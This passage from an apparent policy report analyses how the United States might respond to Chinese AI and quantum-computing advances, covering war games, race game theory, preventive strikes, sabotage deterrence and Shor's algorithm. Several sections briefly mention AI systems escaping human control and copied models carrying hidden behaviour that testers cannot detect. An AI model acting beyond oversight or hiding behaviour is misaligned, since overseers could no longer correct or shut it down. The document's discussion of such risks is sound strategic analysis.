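The rules explain much of why the agent kept finding whatever the members had left exposed, which impressed CSIS. Suppose each side had 30 tokens to place on ten targets. If the defender put three on each, an attacker who could see this would need only six to win a target, and so could take five. If the defender concentrated its tokens, the attacker could choose less defended targets. Real attackers have much the same advantage, so the game illustrates the problem fairly. But the result would have been similar with a human playing Beijing, and without a second game against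 a China with weaker AI, nobody can tell how much difference Mythos-level AI made.

The premise was also less alarming than it sounds, because the members were defending against a China that had caught up with an old American model and was perhaps not ahead. If Chinese models trail by four to eight months overall, one would match Mythos by the end of 2026, at least six months before the scenario is set. The gap in hacking ability looked wider, however, in the British and American tests of K3.

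In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who led the members' side, says that China is "no longer months behind us", but a press report reprinted in the same statement has him putting the gap at three to five months. He wanted "a decisive American lead in the AI race" and suggested including cyber weapons in military aid to allies. Of the four possible responses, this is building up, extended to allies.

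According to press accounts reprinted by the committee, the members also had to judge whether moving American forces would deter China or make the crisis worse. That decision is the most relevant to confrontation with China, but the members played behind closed doors, and CSIS's account describes where they put their defences but not what they decided about the forces. CSIS also urged Congress to fund more exercises with AI opponents and to work on them with think tanks, which would benefit CSIS, itself a think tank.

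### What happens to the runner-up

Researchers mainly at British universities have run a longer game, Intelligence Rising, in which China can win. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. Two teams represent the American and Chinese governments, and two represent technology companies. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses up to two policies and divides its research effort among AI projects, and it can keep either choice secret. The most advanced level of AI in the game is "radically transformative AI", meaning systems that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

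In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from building an advanced AI system. The attacker was sometimes China and a Chinese company, and sometimes the United States and an American one. The attack was often a cyber operation to halt or steal the leader's research. Some games ended in military conflict, which never improved the outcome, and a few ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Players seem to have reasoned that a rival with such a system could dominate them permanently, so waiting was more dangerous than attacking.

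Taiwan came up often. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded the island to seize its chip factories, mainly because of the competition for computing power. The invasions set American companies back considerably but did not stop AI progress.

Agreements to slow down or to develop the technology jointly were rare, and when players reached one, somebody usually cheated. The facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and cheating was harder if the teams had put more effort into verification. By this standard, a dialogue without inspections, like the one Trump and Xi set up in 2026, would offer little protection.

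Running the games made the facilitators more worried about a war over AI and more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, provided that an agreement already guaranteed the independence of Western states. They had noticed that players who took the part of the Chinese government tended to be careful about safety. This is weak evidence of how Beijing would behave. Most of the groups came from universities, training courses, think tanks and companies, and about half of the games took place in Britain, so the players were acting out what they imagined Chinese leaders would do.

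Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three facilitators also helped design the game and write the paper. They had filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. The game's design also explains some of the results. Companies race ahead unless governments act early, so governments usually seemed slow. Players also know when the session is about to end, and a team that cheats or attacks on the last turn avoids the consequences. Real governments would face those consequences, which gives them more reason to hold back. They might still attack if they believed that the rival's AI would leave them no future worth protecting.

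### How much the exercises can tell

Six sessions of Two Moonshots, with ten to 16 players each, would involve at most 96 people. That is enough to find out what experienced people disagree about, but too few to estimate how likely a president's advisers would be to recommend sabotage or talks. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of another RAND scenario, about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants. Adding sessions has limited value if the organisers keep inviting the same kind of person.

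RAND chose players for their careers and knowledge, and found some through its own AI specialists or because they had shown an interest in AI. In the four sessions of Robot Insurgency, 17 of the 50 players took part as current or former officials and the other 33 as analysts, 15 of them junior. One group was all officials, while another had one official among 12 players. Such groups probably take AGI more seriously than a typical cabinet would. Several donors behind RAND's work, including Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, are prominent funders of research on AI's dangers. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, but its choice of scenarios could still reflect what interests them.

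The short format also affects what players choose. Players who have two hours and a list of prepared options are likely to choose from the list. They can doubt the briefing, as RAND's players did, but they can't send anyone to check it. Checking can matter more than further argument about policy, as the mistake over Baotou and the tests of K3 showed.

The biggest omission is the reaction of people outside government. RAND's players didn't have to deal with falling share prices, complaints from chip companies or voters facing higher prices. In the real cases of 2025 and 2026, commercial interests and the trade truce did much to stop Washington from acting on its alarm, so a game without them probably makes drastic measures look easier than they would be. Leaving out the public could have the opposite effect, since outside pressure can also push a president to do more, as it did with Eisenhower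 after Sputnik. Nobody plays the president whom RAND's players advise, either. Trump overrode much of the official concern about chips in 2025, and a different president might have gone further than the advisers wanted.

The exercises are better at showing which preparations are missing. When separate groups keep asking for the same thing, such as a quick way to test a claim of AGI, the government can start building it without knowing whether the scenario will ever happen. The exercises also reveal conflicts between plans that make sense separately. One office can plan to punish China for a cyberattack while another plans to work with China against a rogue AI, and the conflict can remain unresolved for years until a crisis forces someone to choose.

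The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommended in August that the government hold an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. To be useful, the exercise would need a scenario in which China is actually ahead, with several versions that differ only in how long the lead is likely to last. If players still wanted to intervene when told that American companies would catch up in six months, the belief in a lasting first-mover advantage would matter less to their decision than RAND's sessions suggest.

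## China reaches AGI first

If a Chinese laboratory built AGI before an American one did, the US government would probably have to respond before it was sure what had happened. AGI has no agreed test, it might arrive in stages, and its owner might hide it. American officials could also wrongly conclude that China had AGI. Their response would depend on how likely they thought it was that China had AGI and how much lasting power they expected AGI to give China.

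### How Washington would find out

American planes could collect radioactive debris from the Soviet and Chinese atomic tests, but an AGI would leave no such trace. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, addresses this problem. In it, political scientist Sarah Kreps points out that AI has no equivalent of a missile count, because most progress happens in datasets, private code and closed computing clusters.

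A public claim would be the easiest case. If the company also released or sold its model, American testers could start work the same day. They needed only a week to find out how good Kimi K3 was at hacking. But officials who read the same results could still disagree about whether China had AGI if, for example, the model outperformed every programmer and chemist it was compared with but couldn't run a warehouse.

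A secret AGI would be harder to identify. Analysts would have to infer its existence from its effects, such as a run of unusually skilful cyberattacks, which could have an ordinary explanation.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, describes four successive phases: the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. Stokes accepts that the phases might blur if AGI's arrival is neither a single event nor observable. Confusion about whether China was on the cusp or already had AGI would be especially dangerous, because Washington might try to stop a programme that had already succeeded, or attack one still years from success.

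CNAS wants the government to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the leading models. Some inputs are visible because few companies make the most advanced chips and large training clusters are hard to hide, as Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, explains in his paper for Kreps and colleagues. But analysts can know where the chips are without knowing who controls them or what they are being used for. A better training method also gets more out of the same hardware. China has far fewer advanced chips than the United States, so if it got ahead, a better method would be a likely reason, and American analysts would find such a method much harder to detect than a new data centre.

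They would also have to judge whether Beijing was trying to build AGI. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers were not aiming at it. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) considers it a mistake to assume that the Communist Party is indifferent to AGI, and cites Xi's call to the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. It argues that the party sees wide use of AI and frontier research as supporting each other. Stokes takes a middle position, that AGI is a rising priority for Beijing but does not shape Chinese AI development the way it shapes Silicon Valley's.

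The middle position fits the mixed evidence best. If it is right, analysts could repeat the mistake they made over China's first bomb, when they assumed that China would do what earlier nuclear powers had done. If they expect a Chinese AGI project to look like an American one, with a giant data centre and a chief executive who promises superintelligence, they could miss one that grew out of work on factory robots.

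### What China could do with it

Stokes argues that building AGI would not automatically make China or the United States dominant. The owner would have to find valuable tasks that the system could do more cheaply than people or simpler software, and sometimes that might prove unworkable. CNAS lists five ways AGI could shift power between the two countries: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and the resulting political effects.

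China would be unusually well placed to raise economic growth by using AGI in factories, but unusually short of chips to run it on. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American AI company Anthropic, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. If that is right, China could build the first AGI but have too little hardware to run many copies, while American companies had weaker models and plenty of hardware. A few thousand artificial engineers could do a lot for chip design or weapons research, but they would not transform an economy that already employs millions of human engineers.

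China's influence over information would grow if people around the world relied on a Chinese model for news and advice, since Beijing could shape its answers. But that influence would last only as long as people trusted the model or had nothing as good. CNAS recommends that the United States offer other countries alternatives compatible with democracy, but it would be difficult to persuade them to adopt an American product that was clearly worse.

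On the military side, Anthropic expects a government to be able to deploy a new AI ability "in weeks, not years". This is plausible for software, such as a tool that finds flaws in computer networks, but new missiles and ships would still need factories, tests and trained crews, however good the design. A Chinese AGI would therefore probably threaten American computer systems well before it changed the balance of forces around Taiwan.

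Loss of control could hurt the country that reaches AGI first. Brundage uses the term to mean that people can no longer oversee, correct or shut down an AI system that is acting against their intentions. If that happened in Shanghai, the system might damage American networks too. The United States would then need help from the people who built it, and would be unlikely to get it after bombing their laboratory.

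The political effects are the hardest to predict. AGI might put people out of work faster than the Chinese government could find them other jobs. It might also strengthen the party's hold on power. Anthropic notes that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove that need. Both could happen at once, and American officials would have trouble telling whether AGI was making China stronger or less stable.

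### Whether the lead would last

Almost every argument for drastic action assumes that the first country to reach AGI would stay ahead. The main reason to expect this is that AI can do AI research, so a better model helps build its successor.

Suppose, for example, that American laboratories are six months behind when a Chinese one reaches AGI, and that AGI doubles the speed of research. By the time the Americans reach AGI, China has made further progress that would previously have taken 12 months. Both countries then advance at the new speed, so the Americans are still six months behind, but the gap in ability is twice as large. If AGI made research ten times faster, the lag would still be six months, but the gap would be ten times as large.

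Even if the United States were only months behind, China could therefore hold a very large temporary advantage. That lead would become permanent only if China used those months to stop the Americans from catching up, for example by sabotaging their laboratories or persuading other countries to commit to Chinese systems for decades.

Anthropic argues that an advantage in chips could make an American lead last, because laboratories discover better methods by running experiments, which take computing power. By the same reasoning, a Chinese lead probably would not last unless AGI quickly helped China to make far more chips or need far fewer.

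An Anthropic paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened chip controls, stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models and gained a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the second, Washington has left the loopholes open, and Chinese companies have caught up or even gone ahead with the help of American chips. Anthropic has an interest in the tighter policies because they would hold back its Chinese competitors. But some evidence supports its case, since executives at leading Chinese laboratories have also named a shortage of computing power as a main constraint.

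Some specialists deny that there is a race to win. *The Myth of the AI Race*, a January 2026 article, calls it misleading to imagine a contest with one finish line and one winner, because the United States and China are on different paths. Even Anthropic dislikes the word "race" for a similar reason and expects a continuing contest for advantage. RAND has studied when an early lead in AGI would bring lasting economic dominance and when the gains would be temporary, which is a more useful question than who is first.

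History gives some support to the sceptics. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but it could not use them to stop the Soviet Union from controlling eastern Europe or building its own bomb. AGI could be different because, unlike atomic bombs, it could help its developers invent better versions. But with American companies only months behind and much better supplied with chips, a Chinese lead would more likely be temporary than decisive. A president could not be sure of that, and the estimate would be much less reliable if the breakthrough came from a method that American researchers did not understand.

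### Why both countries might hurry

Beliefs about first-mover advantage would shape policy long before anyone had AGI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a game between two countries. Each decides once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by spending less on reducing risks. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives the larger reward, while the other receives a smaller reward from using the technology later.

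A numerical example shows the trap. Suppose coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. If both countries accelerate or neither does, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, it is certain to come first. If the country that comes first built its AGI in haste, both countries lose 3, because an accident could harm both.

| | China keeps to the baseline | China accelerates |
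|---|---|---|
| **US keeps to the baseline** | 6 each | US −1, China 7 |
| **US accelerates** | US 7, China −1 | 3 each |

The United States gets more by accelerating, with 7 instead of 6 if China holds back and 3 instead of −1 if China accelerates. China faces the same choice, so both accelerate and get 3 each, although they could have had 6 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title.

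If the harm from haste rises from 3 to 5, an agreement can hold, because the United States gets 6 by holding back when China does and only 5 by accelerating. But if American officials expect China to cheat, they still do better by accelerating, because they get 1 instead of −3. In this version of the game, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from haste is more than half the difference between the payoffs for coming first and second. Narrowing that difference can therefore also make restraint stable. If coming second were worth 6 instead of 2, restraint would be stable even if the harm stayed at 3.

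Abraham and colleagues reach the same general result. Countries accelerate when they value being first more than they fear the risks. If they fear the risks more, they may accelerate anyway, but cooperation becomes more stable. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also considers dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, and finds that they could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate against the technology's spread.

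The simple game leaves out a lot. It assumes that the two countries are identical, have the same information and cannot attack each other. It also assumes that governments set the pace of development, which in the United States is mostly up to companies. And it ends when one country reaches AGI, so it does not cover the decision the United States would then face about how many precautions to drop in order to catch up.

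Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether it would be safer for AGI to arrive quickly. Brundage thinks speed is the danger. In 2025 he found that companies gave outside testers days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage also points out that the United States and the Soviet Union had years to work out how to live with each other's nuclear weapons, while the balance in AI could change within weeks. He worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other before any person understands what is happening.

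Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI. She blames deep uncertainty for the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. Faster progress would shorten that period, provided governments could see enough of that progress through published tests and the size of computing clusters. She also hopes AGI could help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

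Some of the disagreement comes from different timetables. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. They also disagree about whether competitors can be open with each other. Brundage has the stronger case on this point, because Kreps herself accepts that China might see an advantage in secrecy. A sudden, secret Chinese breakthrough would combine what both of them fear, leaving American officials with very little time or information.

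### Building, copying and bargaining

An article listed by CNAS (2025) describes proposals for dealing with AGI that range from a government "Manhattan Project" to military attacks on anyone who tries to build it, and urges humility about both. Most of what Washington could do falls between these two.

A national crash programme would be the closest equivalent to the response to Sputnik. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended one, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to reach AGI first. After a Chinese success the aim would be to catch up, which is easier in one respect, since researchers would know that AGI was achievable. Unlike the Manhattan Project, however, the programme would rely on its rival's suppliers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that components from existing supply chains could hide Chinese devices for spying or sabotage,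 that most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and that moving production to the United States would take years. Security at the leading laboratories is also far too weak to stop a determined state. Fixing these problems first would slow the programme, but ignoring them might hand its results to China.

US officials would almost certainly tighten export controls, because they already have the laws and staff to do so. According to Transformer, the Biden administration came to rely on chip controls as its main way to stop China from reaching AGI first, apparently influenced in part by RAND and former Google CEO Eric Schmidt. If China succeeded anyway, critics would call the policy a failure, but controls might still be worth having because they could limit how many copies of the AGI China ran and slow the training of the next version.

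CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Stokes thinks China's alleged record of stealing American technology would justify this, but he notes that US intelligence agencies have not been organised to steal technological secrets for decades. Theft might not always be necessary. DeepSeek published the method behind R1, and American companies could distil a Chinese AGI that was on sale, as the White House accused Moonshot of doing to an American model. Anyone who copied the model itself would have to check it for hidden behaviour before using it for anything important, and testers do not yet have a reliable way to do that.

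Another advantage of copying over sabotage is that it reduces China's lead without destroying anything. If American intelligence officers could tell the president that they expected to have the technology within months, a military attack would be much harder to justify.

Talks would be awkward for a US government that had just lost its lead. Anthropic supports dialogue with Chinese experts on AI safety but believes it works best when the United States is well ahead. A lead may help in winning concessions, but a government that has fallen behind has more need to know what its rival is doing, and the dialogue that Trump and Xi set up in 2026 would at least give it someone to ask. Washington could also still offer chips. If China had AGI but too few chips, it might agree to inspections, or to share safety research, in return for more. Such a bargain would be very unpopular in Congress, since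 it would help a rival with the best model in the world run more of it.

Verification would be another obstacle. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two political scientists who also contributed to the work by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI systems are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe suggest a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for instance by giving them separate hardware. Companies would join so they could sell to the member governments. The plan would require less of governments than a treaty on AI as a whole, but the only country with AGI would have little reason to join until its rivals were close behind.

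### When a preventive attack looks attractive

Preventive attacks come from a problem with promises. A rising country may offer to behave well, and may mean it, but once it is strong nobody can hold it to the offer. A declining country may therefore prefer to fight now, while its chances are better, even if both would be better off with a deal. (Brundage calls this a pre-emptive war, a term that strategists more often use for an attack on an enemy who is about to strike.)

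The choice can be written as a simple calculation. All the numbers here are illustrative, on a scale where 1 is the best outcome for the United States. Suppose it has a 0.7 chance of winning a war now, and that the war would cost it 0.2. War is then worth 0.5. Waiting is worth 0.6 if China's lead proves harmless and 0.1 if it proves decisive. If p is the chance of a decisive lead, waiting is worth

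0.6 × (1 − p) + 0.1 × p = 0.6 − 0.5p.

War looks better when this falls below 0.5, which happens when p is above 20%. A president could therefore choose to attack while believing that China's lead would probably be harmless.

The result depends heavily on the cost of war. If nuclear retaliation raised that cost from 0.2 to 0.7, war would be worth nothing, and waiting would be better even if a decisive Chinese lead were certain. If instead the cost stayed at 0.2 but the chance of success fell from 0.7 to 0.5, war would be worth 0.3, and p would have to be above 60% to justify it.

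Finding out more before deciding can be better than either attacking now or simply waiting. Suppose p, the probability that China's lead is decisive, is 30%, so that war now is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.45. If the president could first learn whether the lead was decisive, and attack only if it was, the expected value would be 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57. This assumes that an attack would work as well later as it would now. Advisers who wanted an immediate strike would have to persuade the president that "the window is closing," and that claim would deserve more scrutiny than anything else in the briefing.

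Officials could also easily overestimate p, the probability that China has a decisive lead. Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that China has AGI, and then receive a type of warning that appears 80% of the time when a rival has AGI and 20% of the time when it does not. The chance that China has AGI then rises to about 31%. If an AGI lead has a 50% chance of being decisive, p is about 15%, and waiting is still better. An official who assumed that having AGI meant having a decisive lead would use 31% for p and recommend war.

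Stokes lists force among the options, though he proposes that agencies study it and work out what intelligence they would need. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes his suggestion that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Stokes calls a military strike the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. William Hartung, an arms analyst at a Washington watchdog group, called the idea of striking data centres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness".

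Data centres are already military targets. Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. Bombing data centres in China would be riskier because China, unlike those countries, has nuclear weapons. A cyberattack would be less likely to start a war, though its planners could easily underestimate the risk. If Beijing thought its AGI was essential to the country's future, it might care more about what the attack had destroyed than about how.

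### Nuclear deterrence after AGI

The political scientist James Fearon thinks the fear of a decisive lead is mostly mistaken. In his paper for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI would not undo the central effect of nuclear weapons, that each side can destroy the other's cities. A nuclear-armed country without AGI could still do that to an invader that had it, however good the invader's drones were, and could resist blackmail over its most important interests.

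Fearon tests this against ways AGI might defeat a nuclear arsenal. If AGI could take over the computers that control the weapons, the owner could disconnect those computers from all networks. If it could design a near-perfect missile defence, the owner could deliver the weapons without missiles. He concedes only the case in which AGI could brainwash a country's leaders, and observes that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems then. He complains that a debate in which one side can give AGI any power it likes cannot produce useful policy.

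His strongest argument concerns uncertainty. A country that wanted to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack would have to get an enormous number of things right the first time, without a realistic test. Even a superintelligent machine would not remove that problem. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, the machine cannot predict the result because it lacks the information. An AGI could run better simulations, but its owner would have no good way to check whether they were right.

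Fearon concludes that neither an all-out arms race nor preventive attacks would be justified. He worries more that AGI would help terrorists and other small groups make biological or chemical weapons, or spread distrust until governments could no longer function well.

Fearon's argument makes waiting less bad in the calculation above. If nuclear deterrence meant that even a decisive Chinese lead left the United States with 0.4 instead of 0.1, war would look better only when p was above 50%. China's nuclear weapons also make war worse, which further favours waiting.

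Deterrence would not protect everything Americans care about. No president would threaten nuclear war over Chinese companies taking over the world software market, or Chinese spies reading the State Department's email. A China with AGI could gain a great deal of influence in these ways without giving the United States a reason to use its nuclear weapons. Fearon's case against a preventive attack is strong, but being second could still harm the United States.

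A government that feared its rival was close to being able to launch a disarming nuclear strike might attack, even if AGI could never make such a strike possible. Karl Mueller of RAND distinguishes strategic reality from what decision-makers think it is, according to the same volume. The missile gap shows that such fears can last for years on poor evidence.

Mueller describes three ways to avert attacks on AGI projects. A country can protect its facilities so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals by being more open or sharing technology. Threats work badly against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it. If China were ahead, it would be mainly up to Beijing to reassure its rivals. It could make an American attack less likely by showing what its AGI could not do, but it might be unwilling to reveal that.

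*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, much as the superpowers made their nuclear forces able to survive a first strike. Washington could do this by itself. A country that expects to survive a rival's temporary lead has less reason to panic about it. Resilience is slow to build, so the work would have to start before China had AGI. Unlike plans to bomb data centres, resilience would be useful even if China never built AGI.

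### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage could prevent the race from reaching that point. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes what it calls mutual assured AI malfunction. If one country made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would disable the project, because both its success and a loss of control over it would threaten their survival. Each country would know this and so would not try. Rivals would start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a LessWrong post about the proposal, describes a final step in which some leaders might consider attacking data centres if everything else had failed.

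One commenter on the post praised its frankness about such attacks but objected that the three men kept describing what they wanted to happen as inevitable, which looked to the commenter like an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. The objection matters because deterrence depends on expectations. If enough officials in both capitals read that rivals are bound to sabotage each other, they will prepare to do it, and each side will see the other's preparations as a reason to hurry.

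The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in other ways. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but nobody has defined how much AI progress would count as a bid for dominance, so ordinary product development could cross that threshold by accident. Nuclear deterrence also works only if nobody carries out the threat, while sabotage of AI projects might be constant and low-level. Its victims would often be unable to tell an attack from a software fault, so they would not know that anyone was trying to deter them.

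American supporters should also consider that a rule allowing laggards to sabotage leaders would first give China an excuse to attack American laboratories, since the United States has the leading AI companies and has so far been closer to AGI. Washington might accept that if it valued safety above its lead, but this is hard to imagine while the president boasts of leading China "by a lot".

### The likely American response

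The US government would most likely respond to a Chinese AGI within the first few weeks by spending more, tightening controls on chips and stepping up espionage. It could take these measures without agreeing on what AGI is, and several would make sense even if the Chinese claim turned out to be false. American companies would bring forward their own releases and spend less time on testing, whether or not the government encouraged them.

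Covert cyber sabotage is much more likely than bombing, because a president could deny it and hope to avoid retaliation. How far officials went would depend on how long they expected China's lead to last, as it did for the players in RAND's exercises. An open attack on the Chinese mainland would be very unlikely as long as the president believed China could and would respond with nuclear weapons. The risk would rise if advisers argued that AGI was about to remove the American deterrent, since the president might then think waiting was as dangerous as war.

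The build-up would probably last for years, because AGI would keep improving and give Congress new reasons for alarm. The chip controls might not last as long. After R1's release, the Trump administration reversed its stricter chip rules within months to protect a trade truce, and China would have more to offer in exchange for chips if it had AGI.

The US response would depend largely on what Beijing did with the technology. If Beijing kept its AGI for the state and used it against American networks, the two countries would quickly cut ties. If Chinese companies sold access to it cheaply, as they do with their current models, American businesses would lobby to buy it, and a US government that wanted to cut ties would have to explain why they should use an inferior system.

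## China can break the encryption in common use

China could pull ahead in codebreaking without any public shock in the United States, because a way of reading encrypted messages is most useful while the people sending them don't know about it. By contrast, everyone would know about a Chinese AGI if companies sold access to it. The United States also has a remedy for codebreaking that it lacks for AGI, since replacement encryption already exists. The damage from a Chinese success would depend largely on how much of the old encryption was still in use.

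### Two meanings of "quantum"

Quantum cryptography could help China protect its own messages, but it would not help it read anyone else's. China's lead in the technique is often mistaken for a lead in codebreaking. A sender transmits a secret key as individual particles of light, and anyone who measures the particles along the way disturbs them, which alerts the sender and the receiver. Federici (2025), in *Vying for Quantum Supremacy*, a staff paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, judges that China leads the world in quantum communications, the field that includes this technique, while the United States still leads in most quantum research.

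Washington is worried about a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, which could break ordinary public-key encryption. The defence against it is post-quantum cryptography, which uses new mathematical methods that run on ordinary computers and involve no quantum physics. Federici notes that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's secret communications and intercepts those of other countries, considers these methods the best protection. The United States could therefore trail China in quantum networks for years and still have safe encryption.

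### How a quantum computer would find a key

Public-key encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, a user picks two huge prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but reading it requires the two primes. In the common version, RSA-2048, the product has 617 digits, and no published method lets an ordinary computer factor it in a useful time. Elliptic-curve encryption, the other main type, relies on a different hard problem and needs much shorter keys.

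In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve both problems. His method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. For example, dividing the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on) by 15 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, which repeat every four steps. Raising 2 to half that number of steps gives 2², or 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. Larger numbers need a little more arithmetic in the last step, but the main obstacle is the length of the pattern. For a 617-digit number, it can be so long that no ordinary computer would ever reach the first repeat.

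Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. A few thousand qubits can represent an enormous number of powers at once, and the machine calculates the remainders for all of them together. Shor's method then makes the possibilities interfere with each other like overlapping waves, so that most of them cancel out. Measuring the qubits after this gives a number from which an ordinary computer can work out the length of the pattern. Without the interference, the measurement would give one remainder at random, which would be useless.

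Because the method needs a pattern of this kind, a quantum computer could not break every kind of encryption. Symmetric encryption, in which both sides already share a secret key, should remain secure if the key is long enough. But most internet connections use public-key encryption to agree on the shared key. An eavesdropper with a quantum computer could recover that key from a recording of the start of the connection and read the rest.

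### How big the machine would have to be

Qubits make errors constantly, so designers combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, November 2026) calculates that 1,450 logical qubits could factor an RSA-2048 number in 2.7 days. On a standard design, this would take just under a million physical qubits, or almost 700 for each logical one. Factoring the number would take about three billion operations of the most resource-intensive type.

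Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break common encryption have fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated 20 million physical qubits, and in 2025 Gidney lowered this to under a million. Two papers in 2026 went much lower by assuming different hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using single atoms held in place by lasers. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Londe, 2026) assumes superconducting circuits that suppress one of the two main types of error on their own.

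| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time to factor one RSA-2048 number |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| Londe, October 2026 | About 23,000 | 3.14 days |
| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | Under 1 million | 2.7 days |
| Sharma and Lau, faster version | 3.2 million | 16 hours |

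The lowest figures depend on hardware that nobody has built. Londe assumes that one type of error would affect a qubit about once a century. If it happened once an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits instead of 23,000. The 10,000 atoms in the title of Cain and colleagues' paper are for a slow attack on elliptic curves. A machine with about 26,000 atoms might break an elliptic-curve key in as little as ten days, but one with 11,000 to 14,000 atoms would need years to factor an RSA-2048 number. All nine of the paper's authors are affiliated with the quantum company Oratomic, which has an interest in making atomic machines look practical.

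According to the same paper, the most advanced quantum processors in March 2026 had at most a few hundred qubits. Experimenters had trapped 6,100 atoms in one array but had not computed with them. Londe's design therefore needed roughly 100 times as many qubits as the best machines had. In 2019, when Google's best-known processor had 53 qubits, the corresponding ratio was nearly 400,000. The gap has clearly narrowed, but qubit counts alone understate the remaining work, because a real machine would also have to run for days with very low error rates.

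Much of that reduction came from better mathematics, published in papers that Chinese researchers can also read. An unpublished improvement could cut the requirement again, and satellite photographs would not reveal it. American intelligence agencies could therefore count China's quantum computers correctly and still misjudge how close China is to breaking RSA.

### Harvest now, decrypt later

A government can record encrypted traffic now and store it until it has a quantum computer that can decrypt it. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, devised a test of whether this is a problem. Let x be the number of years that secrets must be kept, y the number of years it will take to replace the old encryption, and z the number of years until such a computer exists. If x + y is greater than z, some secrets will come out too soon.

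Suppose that secrets must last 15 years, replacement takes seven and the machine arrives in ten. A message sent on the last day of the old encryption, in year 7, should stay secret until year 22. China could read it from year 10, so it would be exposed for 12 years:

15 + 7 − 10 = 12.

A message sent today would be exposed for five years. If the replacement took two years instead of seven, the longest exposure would fall from 12 years to seven. Even an instant replacement would leave today's message exposed for five years if China had already copied it. Secrets that only had to last two years would be safe even with a seven-year replacement, because the last of them would expire in year nine, before China could break the encryption in year 10. The danger is greatest for information that must stay secret much longer, such as weapons designs and the names of agents.

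Digital signatures prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software. A forger needs the machine at the time of the forgery, so stored copies don't help. But if China had the machine before the replacement was finished, it could also sign malicious software updates in an American company's name.

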